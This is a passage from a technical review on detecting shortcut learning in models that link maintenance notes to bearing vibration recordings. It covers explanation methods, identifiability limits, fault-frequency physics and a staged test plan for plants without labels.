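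Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, applied explanations to models trained without task labels. Such a model turns inputs $x$ and $x'$ into vectors $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$, and their similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network to divide each entry among the input's features. Combining the results gives

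$$\mathrm{BiLRP}=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every contribution from one input by every contribution from the other. The resulting table shows which pairs of features make the two inputs similar.

PubMedCLIP, a contrastive model of medical images and captions, gave similar vectors to X-rays of COVID-19 patients partly because the images contained similar printed text. Explanations of this similarity revealed the printed text without using diagnoses or the source of each image. A classifier built on these vectors had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. On images from the more varied of its two sources, accuracy was 75.2% and the false-positive rate was 40%, measured on only 25 negative images.

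The same analysis showed that the original CLIP model relied on a logo when it compared photographs of garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every truck photograph lowered a classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, and removing the internal features that responded most to text restored it to 85.0%. Two other models, trained on images without captions, relied on the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come more from the training method than from the data. Text in an image is especially useful for matching images with captions, much as an asset code is useful for matching notes with recordings.

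For a note and a recording, the table would have words along one side and frequencies along the other. The formula should still work with two different encoders, because the similarity is still a sum of products. A high value for "check at next stop" and the frequency of the gearbox's hum would show that the model links the two. Averaging or clustering the tables for many pairs would separate links that recur across pairs from oddities of one recording.

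Kauffmann and colleagues tested only images, but one of their experiments used frequencies. They examined a detector that flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much from photographs of good products. They inserted a step that converts the image into frequencies and back, which leaves the output unchanged but lets LRP assign contributions to frequencies. The detector relied partly on fine-grained noise. When they switched to a smoother method of shrinking the photographs, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input during both stages largely solved the problem. The frequency conversion would also work on raw vibration, where a new sensor with a different filter could cause a similar failure. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found flawed reasoning in every detector it examined, at least in some cases.

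Two groups have tried explanations on sensor data. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, added a spike to the first point of every training example in one of two classes. They then measured how strongly the loss reacts to each time point $t$, averaged over the $n_c$ examples of class $c$:

$$\delta_{t,c}=\left|\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{it}}\right|,\qquad \mathrm{SAG}(c)=\frac{\max_t\delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t\delta_{t,c}}$$

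A score near 1 means the model's sensitivity is concentrated at one point. The evaluation covered 24 datasets, including heart traces and accelerometer data, in which the spike had clearly harmed the model. With a threshold of 0.15, the score identified the altered class in 19 datasets (79%) and flagged nothing in the original data. But the highest score on the original data was 0.146, so a slightly lower threshold would have caused a false alarm. In the altered datasets, the score also flagged four of the 24 classes that had no spike.

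A roller's resonance lasts for the whole recording, so this score would probably miss it in the raw signal. In a spectrum, the resonance is concentrated at a few frequencies and might stand out, but the peaks of a damaged bearing might stand out too.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, searched models of heart traces and medical images for unusual explanations and unusual internal features. The heart traces contained artificial static noise. Once a person has confirmed a few affected examples, the researchers find a direction $h$ in the model's internal activations $a(x)$ that represents the artefact. They rank all other examples by

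$$s(x)=h^{\top}a(x)$$

and a person checks the highest-ranked ones, which improves the estimate of $h$ for the next round. The search can also begin without examples, by splitting the activations into their main directions. Pahde and colleagues caution that a person must still work out what each direction means, and that none of them need correspond to the artefact.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates more of this for image models. Its method maps the connections between a network's internal concepts and looks for those that the model relies on to identify a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased surroundings. For a maintenance log, it is hard to know what unbiased surroundings would look like.

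### How many labels each method needs

Researchers often call a search unsupervised because nobody has to name the shortcut, but it may still need fault labels or an expert's help. The table lists these requirements separately.

| Method | Task labels | Other human input | Tried on sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELUNKA (Parent and colleagues) | None | Judging the associations | No |
| SpurLens (Hosseini and colleagues) | Whether the object is present | None for the search | No |
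| Search from errors (Yang, Lee and colleagues) | Correct answers | Reviewing every proposal | No |
| Low-entropy selection (Koebler and colleagues) | Classes | A description of each class | No |
| Just Train Twice | Classes | Usually a validation set with the cue marked, to choose settings | No |
| Learning speed (Zhu and colleagues) | None for training | None for training | No |
| Explained similarity (Kauffmann and colleagues) | None | Inspecting explanations | No |
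| Gradient score (Ibarra and colleagues) | Classes | None beyond a threshold | Yes, with planted spikes |
| Internal directions (Pahde and colleagues) | Classes for the tested models | Confirming a few examples | Yes, with planted noise |

A few examples can help a great deal if an expert has already named the cue. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of images with and without a cue, such as a medical device in a chest X-ray. It averages the vectors for each group and assigns every other image to the group with the closer average, without extra training. On chest X-rays, weighting the groups by their estimated size raised a simple classifier's worst-group accuracy from 35.6% to 71.0%, and a new contrastive loss added only two more points.

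Just Train Twice, which had to infer the groups from errors, reached 57.3% on the same X-rays. It used a different network, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The contrastive loss also used patient identity, giving most weight to pairs from the same patient with the same diagnosis but a different cue. In a maintenance log, asset names could replace patient identity, but the method would still need the diagnoses.

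Of the methods in the table, SPELUNKA, learning speed and explained similarity fit unlabelled maintenance data best. However, choosing their settings can still involve labels. An engineer has to set the number of top-ranked recordings, the cut-off between fast and slow pairs or the number of clusters, and would normally pick the value that finds the most known shortcuts.

As a substitute, the engineer can plant cues by adding a faint tone to the recordings of a randomly chosen set of notes and a meaningless word to those notes, then retrain the model and check whether the search finds the pair. Repeating this with tones of different strengths and in different numbers of notes gives a detection rate for each. Adding the same tones and words to unrelated pairs gives some idea of the false alarms. The detection rate may be too high for natural cues, since a clean tone is easier to find than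 an analyst's habits. This kind of search can't prove that a feature is spurious, so each candidate still has to go through the replacement tests. *UNMASK* similarly looks for suspicious attributes in text, then tests whether the classifier relies on them.

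## Physics, time order and new sites as substitutes for labels

A search can find a suspicious link between a phrase and a signal, and a replacement test can show that a model relies on it. Neither can show whether the link is spurious using only the notes and recordings. Answering that question requires outside information, such as how a damaged bearing vibrates, when a fitter replaced it, or how well the model performs at another plant.

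### Why the pairs alone are not enough

Suppose that a roller's log contains 1,000 pairs. Half of the recordings have a peak at 90 Hz, and the notes divide as follows.

| | Peak at 90 Hz | No peak |
|---|---|---|
| Note mentions BPFO | 400 | 100 |
| Note does not mention BPFO | 100 | 400 |

Two histories could produce this table. In one, the bearing's outer ring is damaged in half of the pairs and causes the peak. Analysts write "BPFO" in 80% of the notes about the damaged bearing and 20% of the others. In the other, the bearing is always healthy. The peak comes from a nearby pump that runs only during the day shift, when half of the pairs are recorded. The day analyst writes "BPFO" in 80% of notes whatever the signal looks like, and the night analyst in 20%.

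The link is real in the first history and spurious in the second, but the pairs are the same. A test that uses only the pairs therefore has the same chance of answering "real" in both. If it is right 90% of the time in the first history, it is wrong 90% of the time in the second. More pairs don't help, because both histories would keep producing them in the same proportions.

The premise that the pairs are the same is the easiest to challenge, since real recordings contain far more than one peak. An engineer might rule out the pump because its hum lacks the sharp knocks of a damaged bearing, but that requires knowing how pumps and bearings sound, which is outside information.

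The definition of real correspondence has the same problem because it depends on what would happen if someone damaged the bearing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, observations never determine the effects of all such interventions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates a related theorem that the causal models that do not have this problem are a vanishingly small share of all possible models.

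*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the limit for models that look for stable features in data from several unnamed environments. In its example, the label agrees with a digit's shape 75% of the time and with its colour 85% of the time. In one case, shape is the stable feature, and colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in half of the data and 90% in the other half. In the other case, colour is stable, and shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Once the halves are mixed, each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in both cases.

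The theorem shows that every such mixture has a rival explanation with different stable features. It assumes that each example's environment is unknown and that the stable features directly cause the label. Vibration is an effect of bearing damage, not a cause, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to maintenance data, but the roller's two histories have the same structure.

Lin and colleagues also built both worlds as image datasets and tested the models after reversing most of the unstable link. The table shows the models' accuracy.

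| Training method | Told the environments? | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which favours examples that a biased model gets wrong | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments from a first model | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method without environment names did well on one dataset and badly on the other. EIIL's success with shape depended on an assumption about which feature the first model would learn, and that assumption was wrong for the second dataset. The searches for confident or quickly learned pairs rely on similar assumptions.

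Metadata can replace the environment names under two conditions. First, given the stable features, the metadata must not help predict the label. Second, some split of the data by metadata must change how each spurious feature relates to the label. Lin and colleagues show that, under their other assumptions, their method needs both conditions. In one simulation, a spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. With only the time of each example as metadata, their method reached 85.4% accuracy on the hardest test set, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training.

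Maintenance metadata often violate the first condition. A bearing's age helps predict damage even when the recording is available, and so does the asset's name if some machines fail more often than others.

Knowing the environments isn't always enough either. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hospitals. Sepsis is present in 30% of patients at one and 70% at the other. At both, a model's warning flag is wrong for 10% of patients, and 80% of patients with sepsis die, compared with 20% of the rest. Among flagged patients, 79% have sepsis at the first hospital and 95% at the second, so their death rates differ by 9.6 percentage points. The same records could come from hospitals where the flag is always right but the care differs. About 340 flagged patients per hospital are enough to detect the gap, but the records can't show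 which explanation is true, however many patients they include.

Agreement between sites isn't conclusive, because differences in patients and care can cancel out. Shahin and colleagues acknowledge that exact cancellation would be unusual, so agreement is still some evidence. They recommend describing results as "consistent with" or "inconsistent with" a stated set of assumptions. Their proof is so general because it places no limit on what the patients' hidden state could be, but physical knowledge can provide one.

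### The outer-race frequency

When the outer ring of a bearing is damaged, the knocks come at a rate that follows from the bearing's shape and the speed of its shaft:

$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{N}{2}\,f_{\text{shaft}}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $d$ is a ball's diameter, $D$ is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and $\varphi$ is the angle at which the balls press on the rings. If the outer ring is fixed and nothing slips, the balls circle the bearing at somewhat less than half the shaft's speed, and each ball strikes the damaged spot once per circuit. With nine balls, $d/D=0.2$, $\varphi=0$ and a shaft at 25 Hz, the balls circle 10 times and produce 90 knocks a second. At 20 Hz, they circle eight times and produce 72 knocks a second.

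A model that has learned what BPFO means should follow that shift. The pump in the second history has its own motor, so its peak would stay at 90 Hz. An 18 Hz shift spans about 115 of the 3,200 values in the mills' spectra, so it would be easy to see.

An engineer can test this with four kinds of recording. For each kind, the table shows how three hypothetical models would rate its similarity to a note about outer-ring damage.

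| Shaft speed | Knocks per second | Model that learned "90 Hz" | Model that recognises the faster speed | Model that learned 3.6 knocks per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz | 90 | High | High | High |
| 25 Hz | 72 | Low | High | Low |
| 20 Hz | 90 | High | Low | Low |
| 20 Hz | 72 | Low | Low | High |

A model that responds to any regular knocking would give high ratings in all four rows. The test works only if the model can infer the shaft speed from the recording or receives it as an input. If the machine always runs at one speed, bearings of another size can replace the speed change. With ten balls and the other values unchanged, the damage would cause 100 knocks a second at a shaft speed of 25 Hz.

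A shift alone is weak evidence, because anything driven by the shaft changes with its speed. Misalignment, for example, produces peaks at one, two and three times the shaft speed, according to *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022). The ratio of 3.6 is more distinctive because it isn't a whole number.

The notes must not reveal the speed. Liu and colleagues built 36,053 training texts for AeroGPT from templates that included the speed and load, and based each text's description of the signal on the type of fault. A model trained on these texts could match a text to its recording by speed, or learn to report periodic impacts for every inner-ring fault, even when the recording contains none.

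Evidence from fault classifiers suggests that many models would fail a speed test. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) trained three networks on data from artificially damaged bearings running at 1,500 revolutions per minute, or 25 Hz. The best network detected 95.6% of real outer-ring faults at that speed but only 58.1% at 900 revolutions per minute. A simple rule that measured the energy at the expected frequency detected 75.1% at the higher speed and 84.4% at the lower one, so the peaks were still present at the lower speed. The rule had the advantage of a threshold chosen with labels for each dataset. It also raised many more false alarms than the best network.

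Decker and colleagues also measured how much each network relied on the fault frequency. They added up the contributions at the expected frequency and its multiples in the envelope spectrum, which shows how often the vibration swells and fades. They allowed a 2% deviation because real bearings don't match the formula exactly. Where the faults had visible peaks, the networks that relied more on these frequencies did better on real damage. With only three networks, this order would arise by chance one time in six.

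Some real faults have no visible peak at the expected frequency, and the networks detected some of these from other features. A model that fails the frequency test on such a fault may therefore not have learned a shortcut. The formula also applies to only a few terms, such as "BPFO", so it can't be used to test a model's grasp of "broken cable" or "next stop".

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the frequency to check individual diagnoses. Its network predicts both the fault and its characteristic frequency, and a program compares that frequency with the theoretical value. The gap was larger for a random wrong diagnosis than for a random correct one 97.0% of the time on one dataset and 87.1% on the other. The network's confidence distinguished wrong from correct diagnoses better, at 98.3% and 96.9%,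 but the gap still helped when confidence was high.

Training the network requires labels, but using it for this check does not. The check is also less independent than it looks, because a network that recognises a bearing and its speed could have memorised the right frequency without detecting any knocks. It is safer to measure the frequency directly in the recordings that a model returns for "BPFO".

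Physics provides an independent test only if training didn't already use it. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a loss that penalises predictions inconsistent with the expected fault frequencies. For a model trained with this loss, a good score on those frequencies would mainly show that the training worked.

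### Adding a fault to a healthy recording

Real recordings of damaged and healthy bearings differ in many ways. An engineer can change less by adding artificial knocks to a healthy recording. Wang, Taal and Fink (2021), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis*, give this recipe:

$$x(t)=\sum_i A_i\,s(t-iT)+\beta\,n(t)$$

Here $n(t)$ is the healthy recording, $s$ is the shape of one knock, $A_i$ is the strength of knock $i$, and $T$ is the time between knocks. The factor $\beta$, which ranges from 0.25 to 2, sets the loudness of the healthy recording. Each knock lasts 5% of $T$. At 90 knocks a second, $T$ is 11.1 milliseconds and a knock lasts about 0.56 milliseconds. The strength of the knocks varies slightly at random, and for inner-ring damage it also rises and falls as the damaged spot turns with the shaft.

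Adding such knocks to a healthy recording of roller R14 leaves R14's resonance in place, so recognising the roller can't explain a change in the model's output. The recording's similarity to "outer-ring damage" should rise, and by more than when the engineer adds equally strong knocks at 80 a second. Inner-ring damage in the same bearing would produce 135 knocks a second, so a recording with knocks at that rate should move closer to "BPFI".

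A plant that has kept only spectra can raise the peaks at the fault frequencies instead. *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* raises them by at least about 3 dB, which doubles their power. This method ignores the exact timing of the vibration, so it can't test a model that works on the raw waveform.

The main objection is that artificial faults are not realistic enough. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the real fault had more side peaks than the artificial one, lacked a peak at twice the fault frequency and had slightly higher frequencies than the formula predicts. A classifier they trained on artificial faults alone identified 59.55% of real recordings correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among the four classes. Adapting it with unlabelled real recordings raised this to as much as 84.18%. The artificial knocks therefore contain useful information about faults, but a model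 trained on real ones may not respond to them. *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025) similarly warns that methods based on simulated motor faults depend on how faithful the simulation is.

A strong response to the right rate and a weak one to the wrong rate are good evidence that the model can use the fault pattern. It may still rely on R14's resonance when both cues are available. To check this, the engineer can filter the fault peaks out of a recording of a damaged bearing. If the similarity to "outer-ring damage" hardly drops, the model is probably relying on something else.

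### Before the note and after the repair

Engineers can use time order to test terms that have no formula. Evidence of a fault should grow before the note and disappear after the repair, while the machine's identity stays the same. An engineer can keep the text fixed, for example "outer-ring damage", and plot its similarity to every recording from R14 over several months. If the model relies only on R14's identity, the line will be roughly flat.

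Experts already use time order when they label sensor data. To label recordings from wind-turbine bearings, Wang and colleagues used three to five years of twice-daily measurements, along with trends, bearing replacements and customers' reports of damage. They also assumed that a bearing's earliest recordings were healthy. This is usually reasonable, but it could miss a fault introduced during installation.

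A rise before the note is weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts write notes after alarms. Suppose a harmless source of noise varies at random and sets off an alarm when it is more than two standard deviations above its mean. Its readings at alarms will average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, while later, independent readings will average the mean itself. A plot averaged over many alarms would show a rise before the note and a fall afterwards, even if nobody repaired anything. The engineer should therefore compare alarms that led to repairs with similar alarms after which the fitters left the bearing alone.

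During a stop, a fitter may also grease the bearing, remount the sensor or restart the machine at a different speed, and any of these can affect the signal. Suppose R14's average similarity to "outer-ring damage" falls from 0.62 to 0.35 after its bearing is replaced. Over the same stop, the average for similar rollers that kept their old bearings falls from 0.40 to 0.34. Subtracting their fall of 0.06 from R14's 0.27 leaves a fall of 0.21 attributable to the work on R14. The subtraction removes the effects of the season and the stop itself, provided they affect all the rollers equally.

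Even then, the model may be detecting fresh grease or a remounted sensor. The best comparison is a stop when a fitter opened the same housing and remounted the sensor without changing the bearing. A plant may have few such stops, and the test needs repair dates, which are often missing or recorded late.

### New assets, authors and plants

Holding out data from new sites tests whether a model transfers. Since a model can recognise individual bearings, the engineer has to keep all of a held-out asset's notes and recordings out of training. The same applies to all notes by a held-out author and all data from a held-out plant. Where one analyst always covers one machine, holding out the machine also holds out the analyst, so a drop in the score won't show which of them mattered.

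Published tests on new "domains" are often less demanding. Vieira and colleagues point out that many studies use the word for a new combination of speed and load, not for new bearings. For example, the two conditions in the gearbox data that Cai and colleagues used for their cross-domain tests come from the same simulator, and the resonance of its frame could be much the same in both.

A model may do worse on a new author's notes because the wording is unfamiliar. In a railway database of about 500 records, Trilla, Mijatovic and Vilasis-Cardona found that different technicians rarely described the same problem in the same way (*Towards Learning Causal Representations of Technical Word Embeddings for Smart Troubleshooting*). If the model's score recovers when someone rewrites the notes in familiar terms, vocabulary caused the drop.

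A good score at a new plant is more convincing, but it can't rule out a shortcut that all plants share. If every mill orders a new bearing only when damage is advanced, "WO written" will predict high peaks at all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that when a spurious link is the same in every environment, no amount of data can separate it from the stable one. Their proof assumes linear relations, normally distributed data and environments that differ only in how the label affects the spurious features.

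When the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of stable ones, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments and $\gamma$ a measure of how much the spurious links differ between them. Doubling that difference cuts the required data to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments only halves the amount needed from each, so the total stays the same. In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that the method identified from 20% to 100%.

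This suggests that one mill with different analysts, machines and forms is more useful than several similar ones. But Zhou and colleagues' general guarantee of success requires more environments than spurious features, so two mills are enough for only one spurious feature.

Equal performance across sites can also mean that a model is equally useless at all of them. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) notes that random predictions satisfy the usual definition of invariance. The engineer therefore has to report the score at each site as well as the differences between sites. A drop in score at a new site is also ambiguous, because a different mix of cases can cause it, as Shahin and colleagues' example shows.

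### Changing something on purpose

A plant can avoid some of this ambiguity by mounting a second sensor on R14. The two sensors record the same bearing at the same moment, but with different resonances. If the similarity to "outer-ring damage" is high for one sensor and low for the other, the model may be relying on how the original sensor was mounted. Before drawing that conclusion, the engineer has to check that the knocks are visible in both signals, because a sensor further from the damage may hardly register them. Adding a sensor is better than moving the old one, because moving it would interrupt the record of the bearing's trend.

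Notes are easier to change. An engineer can delete or reword phrases, though someone who knows the machines should check that reworded notes keep the same diagnosis. The engineer can also ask two analysts to describe the same alarm separately. Assigning analysts to machines at random for a few months would break the link between an analyst's writing habits and a roller's resonance in the new data.

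A plant could also ask analysts to write about a random sample of recordings, including those with no alarm. Shahin and colleagues similarly recommend measurements taken from every patient, which remove the effect of a doctor's decision to order a test. They show that two such tests can reveal whether the outcome depends on the site itself, provided that the underlying state has two values and occurs at different rates at the two sites. The tests' errors must also be independent of each other, and their error rates must be the same at both sites. Two analysts looking at the same spectrum would probably make some of the same mistakes, so their errors wouldn't be independent. The errors in a vibration reading and a measurement of metal particles in the oil would be closer to independent.

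### An order of tests for a plant without labels

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. A model that fails either of the first two isn't worth testing further until someone has retrained it.

| Test | What a failure would justify | What a pass would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace the text, then the recording, with one from another asset | Treating the model as one that ignores an input | Saying that it uses both, perhaps only to match identities |
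| 2. Shuffle notes within each asset | Using it at most to find the right asset | Saying that something about the event matters, such as the fault, load or season |
| 3. Hold out whole assets, then authors, then plants | Keeping it away from new ones until someone finds the cause | A supervised trial on similar assets, since shared shortcuts may remain |
| 4. Change the shaft speed and add artificial knocks | Not trusting it on that fault term, after checking that the knocks are realistic | Saying that it responds to the physical pattern behind that term |
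| 5. Compare recordings before and after repairs with those from unrepaired machines | Not using it to follow a fault or confirm a repair | Saying that it tracks something the repair changed |
| 6. Reword notes and add a second sensor | Retraining with more varied wording or mountings | Ruling out the particular wording or mounting as the explanation |

A model that passes all six tests for "BPFO" on several rollers would be a reasonable choice for ranking alarms about outer-ring damage on similar rollers. The plant would still have to test "broken cable" separately. It could not use the fourth test there, because no formula gives the frequency of a broken cable.
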